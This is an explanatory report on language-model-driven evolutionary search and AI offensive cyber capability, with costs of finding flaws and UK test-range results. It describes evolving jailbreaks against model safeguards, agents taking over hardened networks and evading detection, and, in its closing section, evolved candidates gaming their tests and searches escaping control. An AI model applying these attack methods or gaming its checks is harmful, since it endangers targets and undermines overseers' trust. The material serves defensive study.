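A language model can make several related changes in one step, so it can make progress where random variation gets stuck. However, each of its candidates takes much more computation to produce than a random one, and some of the success credited to evolution may come from giving the model many tries. In the strongest security results so far, the search improved the instructions or tools of an AI system that looks for bugs, rather than evolving an attack program directly.

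### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

In evolutionary search driven by a large language model (LLM), the LLM writes the new candidates and an automatic test still determines which ones survive. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this method in 2023 to find new mathematical constructions. The company's AlphaEvolve applied it in 2025 to a wider range of algorithms and to the low-level code that runs on specialised chips.

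*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A person writes instructions for the task, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidates.
2. The system picks programs from its archive and puts them in a prompt for the model.
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system compiles and runs the changed program, and the evaluator scores it.
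5. Correct programs with high scores go into the archive, and the system returns to step 2.

The archive has to keep varied programs as well as good ones. Otherwise, descendants of one early success soon fill it, and the model receives only versions of the same idea. One solution is to run separate populations, called islands. Another is MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into a grid by some feature, such as program length, and keeps the best one in each cell, so a long program competes only with other long programs.

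AlphaEvolve has improved data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit designs, according to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). A computer can score all of these automatically, but people still have to do a lot of work before the search can start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out what to reward.

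The method is no longer limited to one company. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### Fewer tests, more expensive candidates

In the earlier example of a file that records its own length, random variation has to make two matching changes at once, which can take a hundred times as many tests as a single change. A model that knows the file format can make both changes together on its first try.

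This knowledge helps most when nearly all random changes break the program. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that it can speed up a search by orders of magnitude. But it covers only what the model could have learned from its training data or its prompt. A model may have learned a public file format very well and still have no information about the private rules of one company's firewall, and it can guess a random key no better than chance.

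Whether the model is worth its price depends on how long each test takes. Under the earlier invented prices, a machine rents for five cents an hour and a model writes a candidate for one cent:

| Time per test | Cost of a random candidate | Cost of a model-written candidate | How many times fewer tests the model must need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.0014 cents | 1.0014 cents | 720 |
| 2 minutes | 0.17 cents | 1.17 cents | 7 |
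| 1 hour | 5 cents | 6 cents | 1.2 |

It therefore makes little sense for a model to write every input for a fuzzer that tests 1,000 inputs a second. It makes more sense to have the model write harnesses, as Google did, because one harness can be used for millions of tests.

### The rules of Core War

Digital Red Queen is the clearest experiment in which a language model evolved programs to attack other programs. Researchers at MIT and Sakana AI published it in January 2026. The attacks took place inside Core War, a programming game from 1984.

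In Core War, two or more programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer. In these experiments the memory was a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and a warrior could have at most 100 instructions. The simulator placed the warriors at random in the ring, then ran one instruction from each in turn. Any warrior could read, run or overwrite any cell. One kind of instruction stops whatever process runs it, so a warrior attacks by getting its opponents to run that instruction. A warrior can also start extra processes, and it keeps running until all its processes have stopped.

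The fitness function rewards a warrior for staying alive and for outliving the others. With N warriors and a battle of T steps, the score of warrior i is

**fitness(i) = Σ (N/T) × (alive(i) / number of warriors alive)**

The sum runs over all the steps, and alive(i) is 1 while warrior i is running and 0 afterwards. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one stops the other halfway through, the winner scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. A warrior that loses late scores better than one that loses early, so the search can rank warriors before any of them wins.

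Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write and rewrite the warriors. The prompt contained a manual for the game's programming language and the warrior to change, but no results from earlier battles. Larger models did not do significantly better in preliminary tests. The archive was a MAP-Elites grid that sorted warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they used. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell, which kept only the best warrior overall, the search did significantly worse.

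### Beating one opponent

In the first experiment, the researchers ran a separate 1,000-iteration search against each of 294 human-written warriors. A warrior that the model wrote in one attempt, without evolution, beat an average of 1.7 percent of them. A set of eight attempts contained a winner against 22.1 percent. The 294 evolved warriors together beat 89.1 percent of the human-written warriors, and beat or tied 283 of them.

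This is a large improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from selection. The evolved set came from about 294,000 attempts, and the paper doesn't report how many opponents the same number of independent attempts would have beaten. The researchers also didn't run the same search with random mutations. They mention that earlier projects evolved warriors by ordinary genetic programming and mostly succeeded only in smaller memories, which suggests that the model's knowledge helped.

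The evolved warriors were also narrowly specialized. On average, each beat or tied with only 27.9 percent of the human-written warriors. Similarly, few of Geneva's strategies worked in every country.

### A growing set of opponents

In the second experiment, the search got harder every round. It started with a human-written warrior and evolved a second one to beat it. The third had to do well in a battle against both, the fourth against all three, and so on. The name "Red Queen" comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

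The researchers did this from 96 different starting warriors and tested the evolved warriors against 317 human-written ones. Over the rounds, the evolved warriors beat or tied a growing share of opponents they had not trained against. One of the best beat 80 percent of the human-written warriors and tied another 4 percent. An attacker who tested candidates on copies of several firewalls might likewise find one that works on more of them, but nobody can infer the size of that benefit from a game.

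Training against older opponents also reduced cycling between strategies. In Core War, as in rock-paper-scissors, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. A search that tests new warriors against only the latest champion can therefore keep rediscovering old strategies. When each new warrior had to face up to ten earlier champions, the number of these loops fell by 77 percent.

Warriors from the 96 runs gradually came to behave more alike, as measured by their scores against each human-written opponent, but their code stayed as varied as before. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* compares this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately. The convergence was weak and showed up only in statistics over many runs. If attack software evolved in the same way, it would probably be easier to recognise by its behaviour than by its code, like the polymorphic viruses that Spafford described.

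Kumar and colleagues also found that they could partly predict how widely a warrior would succeed from its code alone. A simple statistical model accounted for 46 percent of the variation. Measuring this directly takes simulated battles against all 317 opponents, so such a predictor could discard weak candidates before they are tested. Li and colleagues used a similar shortcut against web application firewalls.

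### What a closed game leaves out

Core War removes most of the obstacles that an attacker faces. The search has an exact copy of the environment where the programs fight, and it can run any number of battles without appearing in a defender's logs. Its opponents don't change unless the researchers add new ones, and no operating system stops the programs from accessing each other's code.

Winning is also easier, because a warrior only has to make the other programs stop, much like an attack that crashes a server without taking control of it. The results are therefore good evidence that a language model and a graded score can produce effective fighting programs in an unfamiliar language, but they are of very little use for estimating how long it would take to get past a firewall.

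The researchers chose a closed game so they could study an arms race without creating usable attack software. The warriors are written for an artificial machine and can't run outside the simulator. The researchers suggest that similar methods could help test real systems before release.

### EVOHUNT

A search can also evolve the advice that an AI security auditor follows. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) divides such an auditor into a language model, a harness and a playbook, which is a set of written instructions for finding vulnerabilities. The harness is the software that lets the model open files, use tools and keep working on a long task (unlike a fuzzing harness, which feeds inputs to a program).

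The EVOHUNT system changes only the playbook, which starts empty. Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security* describes a loop of three AI agents. One audits a program, another compares the audit's findings with the known answers, and a third rewrites the playbook to correct the mistakes. The two playbooks EVOHUNT produced reached about 1,600 and 2,200 lines. Each developed through a single line of descent, so the method is closer to the one-parent, one-child algorithm described earlier than to a search with a large population.

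The researchers used vulnerabilities disclosed from 2023 to 2025 to develop the playbook and tested it on ones disclosed in 2026, so that it couldn't succeed simply by storing the answers. They included only serious flaws that an outside attacker could reach.

On 371 test cases, an agent using the open-source model GLM with an evolved playbook found the vulnerability in about 42 (11.3 percent), while OpenAI's commercial product Codex Security found it in about 34 (9.2 percent). If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one comparison out of three, treating the results as independent samples. The systems also used different models and harnesses, so the comparison can't show how much the playbook contributed.

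The better evidence is that the same GPT-based agent produced six times as many working exploits with an evolved playbook as without one. Playbooks also transferred between models. A playbook that a stronger model had helped write made weaker models substantially better, and a small Qwen model recovered most of the performance at about a third of the cost per case.

The teaching campaign took a month and cost about $1,400 in subscriptions. Maintainers of 18 open-source projects have confirmed 28 vulnerability disclosures that came from the system, one of which earned a $1,500 bounty. These are a small fraction of the system's thousands of findings, although some of the unconfirmed ones may also be real.

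The playbook that the GPT agent developed required it to reproduce an exploit before reporting anything, and a sample of its findings contained no false alarms. The GLM agent's playbook included more than thirty instructions to keep looking. That agent found more flaws but left people with more reports to check. Each playbook came from a single training run, and an AI model judged the findings, so luck and judging errors may explain some of the results. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

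### Searching over whole teams of agents

AgentFlow (Hanzhi Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches over harnesses, and each candidate describes a team of AI agents and how they work together. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues report in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) that AgentFlow found ten zero-days in a widely used web browser while running for seven days on 192 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The browser's maker confirmed all ten. Two were critical and could let an attacker escape the sandbox, the restricted environment where a browser runs untrusted code.

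The search took 32,256 GPU-hours, or about 3,200 for each zero-day. It used an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Records of which code had run, reports of memory errors and logs of the agents' actions gave the system much more information than success or failure alone.

The choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. One model passed between 20 and 80 percent of 89 computer tasks, depending on which publicly ranked harness it used. Riegler and colleagues tested a very small model on a program with nine planted vulnerabilities. The model found all nine when it worked within a hand-built system of pattern matching, stored test inputs and crash detection. Without that system, it caused no crash that revealed a flaw and identified only two flaws by their location in the code, so most of the ability came from what people had built around the model.

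Some searches let an agent rewrite its own harness. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks an agent from an archive, has a language model modify the agent's source code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. It keeps several lines of descent, so it can later return to one that looked unpromising. The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles the self-improving attacker in the 2018 essay more closely than earlier systems did, but it improves a coding agent and doesn't spread to other machines.

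### When the search fits its tests too closely

An evolved harness can become too specialised, as the first Core War warriors did. *Shuttle* (2026) evolved a procedure for finding flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. In an early version with few constraints, the procedure went from finding 25.2 percent of known flaws to finding 88.5 percent on the projects it had trained on. On four new projects, it found between 31 and 96 percent. The procedure had also become so elaborate that it used 26.6 times as much text per project.

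The researchers then hid the training projects' code from the agent that proposed changes, and had another agent reject changes that seemed too specific. On 13 new projects, the evolved procedure found an average of 70.3 percent of the flaws of medium or higher severity, compared with 28.6 percent for the original procedure using the same model. Each audit cost $4.92 in model fees. With added steps to filter and verify its findings, the evolved procedure came third in a public contest with 896 researchers.

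Detailed feedback was probably essential. The full system traced each missed flaw to the stage of the audit where it was lost, and its score on the training projects rose from 28.7 to 64.1 percent over four rounds. A simpler version, given only a list of missed flaws, ended at 22.1 percent, lower than where it started. But the researchers had the resources for only one complete evolution of the full system, so it isn't clear how reliably other runs would match that result.

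*MetaVul* (2026), another search over harnesses, guards more strictly against memorised answers. It gives each agent only the data it needs and keeps the final test cases out of the search.

### Attacks on a model's refusals

Riegler and colleagues also evolved attacks on the safeguards of two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Five copies of a small model wrote requests meant to get harmful answers. The system made 225 attempts against each target over 15 generations, keeping the two best attacks in each generation.

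According to an AI judge, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from 33.3 percent in the first two generations to 65.8 percent in the last eight. One of the researchers read the answers that the judge had counted as successes and found that 103 of the 225 attempts had produced usable harmful content. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the judge counted 40 percent of the attempts as successful, but the researcher found usable harmful content in none. The judge had often misclassified well-organised refusals as compliance.

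A search that relied only on this judge could therefore improve its score against Claude without getting closer to a working attack. Both targets are old models by late 2026, so the rates don't show how well such a search would work against current models.

### Evolution against repeated attempts

Someone with a fixed budget for a language model could spend it on evolution or on repeatedly asking the model to solve the whole problem from scratch and keeping the best answer. Researchers have often compared these methods by giving each the same number of candidates. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that this gives evolution a much larger budget of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Model companies usually charge by the token.

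One study examined 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks, including two mathematical puzzles and the scheduling of database transactions. A candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens in the evolutionary runs, compared with 4,100 to 6,000 for an independent attempt, mainly because an evolutionary prompt includes the program to be changed and part of the archive, both of which grow during the search. On average, one evolved candidate used about as many tokens as six independent attempts.

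When Oved and colleagues gave evolution and independent attempts the same number of tokens and removed programs that had cheated their tests, most of evolution's advantage disappeared. Evolution's best result was at most 5 percent better in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and slightly worse in one of those 12. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23 to 28 percent better. The aim of that problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The researchers think evolution did well there because a good arrangement can be improved many times.

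The comparison may somewhat underrate evolution because it stopped when the independent attempts ran out. By then, more attempts were adding little, while the evolutionary runs were still improving. None of the five tasks involved security.

A simple calculation shows when evolution should be worth the extra cost. Assume that a solution needs several separate improvements and that the language model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each one right. An independent attempt has to get them all right at once. An evolutionary search with graded feedback can keep each improvement and work on the next, but each candidate costs six times as much.

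| Improvements needed | Average cost of independent attempts | Average cost of evolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 180 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 240 |

The unit of cost is one independent attempt. With pass/fail feedback, evolution loses this advantage and still pays the higher price.

Security problems fall in different rows. Getting one SQL injection past ModSecurity belongs in the first row, since a grammar alone could do it in about 12 tries. AFL took many small steps to get from the word "hello" to a valid image, so that problem belongs far below the last row. A complete attack on a well-defended machine probably also takes several steps, but the attacker may not be able to tell when each one has worked.

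Some evidence suggests that evolving a system works better on security tasks than running the same one repeatedly. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues) describes an agent that rewrites its own harness after failed attempts, and reports that it solved hacking challenges that a fixed agent couldn't solve even with 16 times the budget. In *Shuttle*, three runs of the original procedure together found 36.8 percent of the serious flaws in the new projects, while a single run of the evolved one averaged 70.3 percent. A fair comparison would also have to match the cost of the runs.

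An evolved playbook or harness is also more useful than an evolved answer to one problem because its owner can reuse it. EVOHUNT's $1,400 teaching campaign would add $1.40 to the cost of each audit if spread over 1,000 audits.

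## Which resources would a search need today, and which runs out first?

Money and computing power rarely run out first. Model fees can be $10 to $20 for a confirmed flaw in ordinary software, and they were $168 for an AI agent that took control of a well-protected test network. An exact copy of the target, expert time, and the chance to fail many times unnoticed are harder to get, and which of these is scarcest depends on the target.

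Most of the recent evidence comes from agents, which are language models that work in a loop with software tools. An agent reads some code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs a test and uses the result to decide what to try next. This isn't evolution, because there is no population or selection. The cost identity from the start still applies, but Geneva tested thousands of candidates that cost almost nothing each, while an agent may make a single attempt that costs over $100.

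### What a flaw costs

Researchers from two security companies, TrendAI and CHT Security, took three days to build a system that searches WordPress plugins for flaws. WordPress is software for running websites, and plugins are add-ons, mostly from outside developers. The system reads a plugin's code, sets up a working copy and tries to confirm each suspected flaw. According to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*, the system found more than 300 critical zero-days in 72 hours of scanning. It used about 222 million tokens, at an average cost of about $20 per flaw.

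These are the vendors' own figures, and TrendAI's Steven Yu warned against applying them to other software. WordPress has more than a million plugins, many maintained by one volunteer. The figures also don't fit together well. At $20 each, 300 flaws cost $6,000, or $27 per million tokens. That is about twelve times what British government testers paid in an experiment described below, so the $20 probably covers more than those tokens.

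The cost of $20 per flaw doesn't seem to cover people's time. Yu's team spent 30 to 60 minutes checking each flaw by hand, which Yu called the main bottleneck. Checking 300 flaws therefore took 150 to 300 hours, so one person working full time would need four to eight weeks to check what the system found in three days. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, checking would add $50 to $100 to the cost of each flaw.

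Forescout, another security company, used AI to examine ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices send and receive internet traffic. Infosecurity Magazine reports that analysing the source code cost about $935, or $2.58 per finding, which works out to about 362 items flagged by the system. The team confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them zero-days, so the analysis cost about $9.44 per confirmed vulnerability and about $14 per zero-day.

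The analysis took 10 hours and the checking took about 80. At $100 an hour, the checking would cost $8,000, almost nine times the model fees, and bring the total to about $90 per vulnerability, which is still very cheap. Forescout estimates that the same work would previously have taken about nine months.

Other searches produce a much higher share of false alarms. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser examined more than 19,000 repositories of code for MCP servers, which connect language models to outside tools. Only 4.1 percent of the vulnerabilities the AI reported were exploitable. At Forescout's price per raw finding, each exploitable flaw would cost about $63, not counting the cost of checking the findings.

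Makers of commercial firewalls usually don't publish their source code, so an attacker has to analyse the compiled program. Forescout found that this cost about six times as much as analysing source code and took twice as long. If the analysis found flaws at the same rate, each would cost about $57 in fees. An attacker can easily afford that, although the rate may well be lower in a thoroughly tested product.

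Pixee's *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026) reports that an AI system found, for about $25, a flaw in WordPress itself that let an outsider run code on a website's server. Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026), apparently about the same flaw, says the search took less than 10 hours and that the flaw was the first of its kind in WordPress's core code in a decade. Both companies sell security products.

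But $25 covers only a search that worked. If only one such search in 100 finds a flaw this serious, finding one costs $2,500 on average. Turning a flaw into an attack takes further work. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* puts the market price of a zero-day browser exploit between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars. Those buyers get finished attack code for a program that many experts have already searched.

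### The UK's test networks

The best public measurements of complete attacks come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI agents try to take them over. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

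AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

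Nobody defended either network. The ranges had no defensive software, and an agent lost nothing by doing things that would normally trigger an alarm.

AISI built its Zero Energy range to be much harder. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate office, administration and research networks. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers deliberately left no route for an attacker to find. The agent started without any login details and had to gain administrative control of the research network.

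AISI expected Zero Energy to withstand every model released in 2026. It published these results for three OpenAI models on 1 December:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs are from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the numbers of runs are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability on this network, because a model with a true success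 rate of 78 percent would achieve that only about one time in twenty.

Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had automated protection software on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for attacks or responding to them. AISI had also switched off an important Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the agents more initial access than the designers intended. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably get into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some share of British company networks on their own.

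### What a larger budget buys

Agents do better when they can use more tokens, but with diminishing returns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The scaling law for fuzzing has the same pattern.

The early doublings are cheap. On AISI's shorter tasks, an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and the most expensive run cost less than $60. About 8 percent of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. Starting from $10, five more doublings would raise the cost to $320, which a criminal group could easily afford, while twenty would raise it to about $10 million.

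The number of tokens an agent needs depends on how long the task would take a person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a rough scale: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price in Zero Energy, about $2.30 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost about $2,300. Raising the token limit 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, made the tasks that the best models could reliably complete about seven times as long, from about 2 hours to 14.

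How an agent divides its tokens between attempts also matters. A hundred attempts of 1 million tokens each can run at the same time, but they may be useless if the task needs one long attempt. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a hundred short attempts would use more than three times as many tokens as one attempt of that length and would probably all fail. Renting more machines therefore doesn't always help an attacker finish sooner.

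Longer attempts aren't always better value either. AISI and the security company Irregular recommend measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as the token budget for each attempt grows, because very short attempts hardly ever succeed. Beyond some point it rises again, because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

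A lot of time and tokens also won't help if the agent never examines the flawed code. PentesterLab (2026) describes Eddie Zhang's tests on a then-unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. An autonomous agent missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. A model on a local machine found it every time because its much simpler harness went through the code file by file.

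In evolutionary search, each evaluation costs as much as one agent run. Evolving better attacks on a network like Zero Energy, with 20 candidates in each of 50 generations, would take 1,000 runs and cost $168,000 at the median price. Even with 20 copies of the network running at once, 50 generations of 15.4 hours each would take 32 days. In practice it would take longer, because a generation isn't finished until its slowest run is.

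Evolution would be pointless on Zero Energy itself, since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time without it. It would make more sense on a network where the agent usually fails, but only if the score measured how far each failed attempt got. EVOHUNT kept its costs to $1,400 by evolving a set of instructions and testing them on single programs instead of whole networks.

### Copies that differ from the target

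An evolutionary search needs a copy of its target to test candidate programs on. An exact copy of an open-source program is free, but an attacker targeting a company's network has to guess its layout, its settings and the age of its software before building a copy.

AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. Even if only one engineer had worked on it, for 800 hours at $100 an hour, it would have cost $80,000, almost 500 times as much as the median attack. AISI could also design any network it liked, whereas an attacker would have to match a particular one.

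The more thoroughly a search explores a copy of a network, the more likely it is to find the places where the copy is wrong. The agents used the mistake in the router's settings to reach internal services without first breaking into the machines that were supposed to stand in the way. This was allowed, because their goal was to take control by any route they could find. But an attack evolved on a copy with this mistake might have depended on it and failed against the real network.

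When the target is a physical device, a failed test can destroy it. Security Affairs' *$536 and 8 Hours* describes how Forescout used Claude to adapt a working exploit to a different model of PLC, a small computer that controls industrial machinery. This took $536, eight hours and expert guidance. When the researchers then asked Claude to extend the attack, one of its test programs permanently disabled the device. A search with a thousand candidates could destroy many devices this way.

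### Tests that miss successes

A search also needs a test that recognises success without a person's help. TrendAI's system tested each suspected flaw on a working copy of the plugin, which removed more than 80 percent of the false alarms. Its agents got stuck when a test needed something the copy didn't have, such as a working payment account or a code sent to a phone. Sometimes a person had to decide whether a feature was a flaw or was meant to work that way.

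A test can also reject a real flaw. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes an AI system that found an unknown vulnerability in widely used media software. The test machines had too little memory to trigger the flaw, so the system couldn't confirm it until a person helped. In an unattended evolutionary search, a test like this would discard the right candidate without anyone noticing.

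AISI's results on other kinds of tasks also suggest that the test matters, because extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of health tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

### Experts and models

Attackers need less expertise than they used to. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can write and run attack scripts on request. In one of RAND's tests, a model saved time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target.

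Even so, experts contributed to most of the results described here. They built the TrendAI system, checked Forescout's findings and guided Claude through the PLC attack. An expert can also tell when a test result is wrong, which may help more than any amount of extra computing. Zero Energy is the strongest counterexample, because its agents received only a goal and had to build or repair their own tools.

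AISI ran the models in that test without the safeguards that the public versions have against cyberattacks. Most attackers would have to get around those safeguards or use open-weight models, which are cheaper and less capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

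This shortage probably won't last. AISI puts the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, and Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027.

### A filter: tries before a block

Getting past a filter takes little computing, and the attacker can quickly test each attempt on the filter itself. The scarce resource is the number of attempts the attacker can make before the owner blocks them.

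Let s be the chance that one try succeeds and d the chance that it gets the attacker blocked for good. If the tries are independent and no try does both, then

**chance of success before a block = s / (s + d)**

If d is 1 percent, the attacker would succeed about 89 percent of the time against ModSecurity, which let through 8.3 percent of grammar-built SQL injections. With the same d, the attacker would succeed 9 percent of the time if only one try in 1,000 got through, and 0.1 percent of the time if one in 100,000 did.

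Evolution is meant to help with the harder cases by raising s from one generation to the next, but this uses up tries, and at 1 percent the attacker gets only about 100 on average. Geneva's first generation alone took 400 tests. So evolution against a live filter is practical only if the filter's owner tolerates many failures or the attacker can keep changing addresses.

A private copy removes this limit, but then the scarce resource is knowledge of the owner's rules, which the copy lacks.

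### A widely used program: turning a flaw into an exploit

An attacker can have as many exact copies of a widely used program as they like, and nobody sees the failed tests. Once the search has produced a list of possible flaws, expert labour is the scarce resource.

Checking the list takes an attacker much less time than it took TrendAI. Yu's team wanted to report every flaw, so it had to check the whole list, but an attacker can stop at the first useful flaw. Forescout's team spent about 13 minutes on each item its system flagged, and 27 percent of the items were real. At that rate, an attacker would confirm a first vulnerability in about 50 minutes on average, or in five to six hours if only 4.1 percent were real.

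Turning the flaw into a dependable exploit is harder, although it's getting easier. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100 percent on individual tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Computing can still be a significant expense for heavily tested programs such as browsers. AgentFlow used about 3,200 GPU-hours for each browser zero-day, which would be $6,400 at an invented rate of $2 per GPU-hour.

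### A monitored network: time before detection

On a monitored network, the attacker has to finish before the defenders notice and respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours. If a security team had cut the agent off within an hour of its start, none of the 12 runs would have succeeded. But the median time fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, so defenders may have less time with each new model.

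There is some evidence, though only from one company's tests of two models, that AI is improving less at staying hidden than at breaking in. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but about the same on evading detection (52 percent, compared with 51 percent).

But an attacker doesn't always need to hide well. When AISI had AI agents search its own cloud systems for weaknesses, one basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of their activity. An agent attacking a company that relied on a system like that might have all the time it needed.

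Companies that sell active defence report that an active defender can make a very large difference. Alias Robotics' *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026), a press release, reports that attackers' success rate fell from 100 percent to 0 when an AI system defended the network. It claims complete prevention in "multiple configurations", which may not mean all of them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes tests built on the same company's software, in which the attacking agent starts with little more than the address of the entry point and must work out the rest of the network itself.

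None of these tests put a leading model against a capable human security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh made the same point about Zero Energy and didn't consider it evidence that a model could evade such a team. A capable team would be an especially serious problem for evolutionary search. An agent may need to get through the network only once, but a search that practised on the live network would have to fail repeatedly, and each failure could alert the defenders and lead them to change the network before the next generation.

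### Orders of magnitude

The estimates below use the invented rates of five cents per machine-hour, $2 per GPU-hour and $100 per hour of expert time.

| Approach | Size of the search | Cost | What is scarcest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving ways past a live filter, as Geneva did | 10² to 10⁴ candidates (measured) | under $1 of computing (estimated) | tries before a block |
| Fuzzing a widely used program | 10⁸ inputs per machine per day (estimated) | about $1 per machine per day, with each new flaw costing more (estimated) | expert work on exploits |
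| Agents reading source code | about 10⁶ tokens per flaw (measured by a vendor) | $10 to $20 per flaw in fees (measured by vendors); about $100 with checking (estimated) | expert checking and work on exploits |
| Evolving an auditor's instructions, as EVOHUNT did | one month (measured) | $1,400 (measured) | past flaws to learn from |
| Evolving teams of agents, as AgentFlow did | 3,200 GPU-hours per browser zero-day (measured) | about $6,400 per zero-day (estimated) | computing |
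| One agent on a hardened network that nobody watches | about 10⁸ tokens (measured) | $168 to $429 (measured) | a capable model without safeguards |
| Evolving attacks on a copy of such a network | 10³ runs (estimated) | more than $10⁵ (estimated) | a faithful copy |
| Any of these methods on a network with a capable security team | unknown | unknown | time before detection |
| Evolving an attack program from random code | unknown; natural evolution used roughly 10⁴¹ operations to produce human brains (estimated) | unknown | a score that rewards the early steps |

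## Could the search escape its operators' control?

Candidates in an evolutionary search often exploit flaws in the test that scores them, so a search can run exactly as programmed and still produce something its operators didn't want. Whether attack software could keep evolving on its own after release is much less certain. AI systems have copied themselves in experiments, but even the researchers most worried about this copying don't attribute it to evolution.

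### Candidates that cheat

For years, researchers relied mostly on word of mouth to share stories of digital evolution producing solutions they hadn't anticipated. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 of these stories from 90 submissions. In many, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted.

One story concerns GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the tests handled missing files, it and the rest of the population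 then got perfect scores.

Another candidate found an attack by accident. Students had written programs to play a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, and one evolved player placed its marks extremely far from the existing ones. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent such a large board, crashed and lost.

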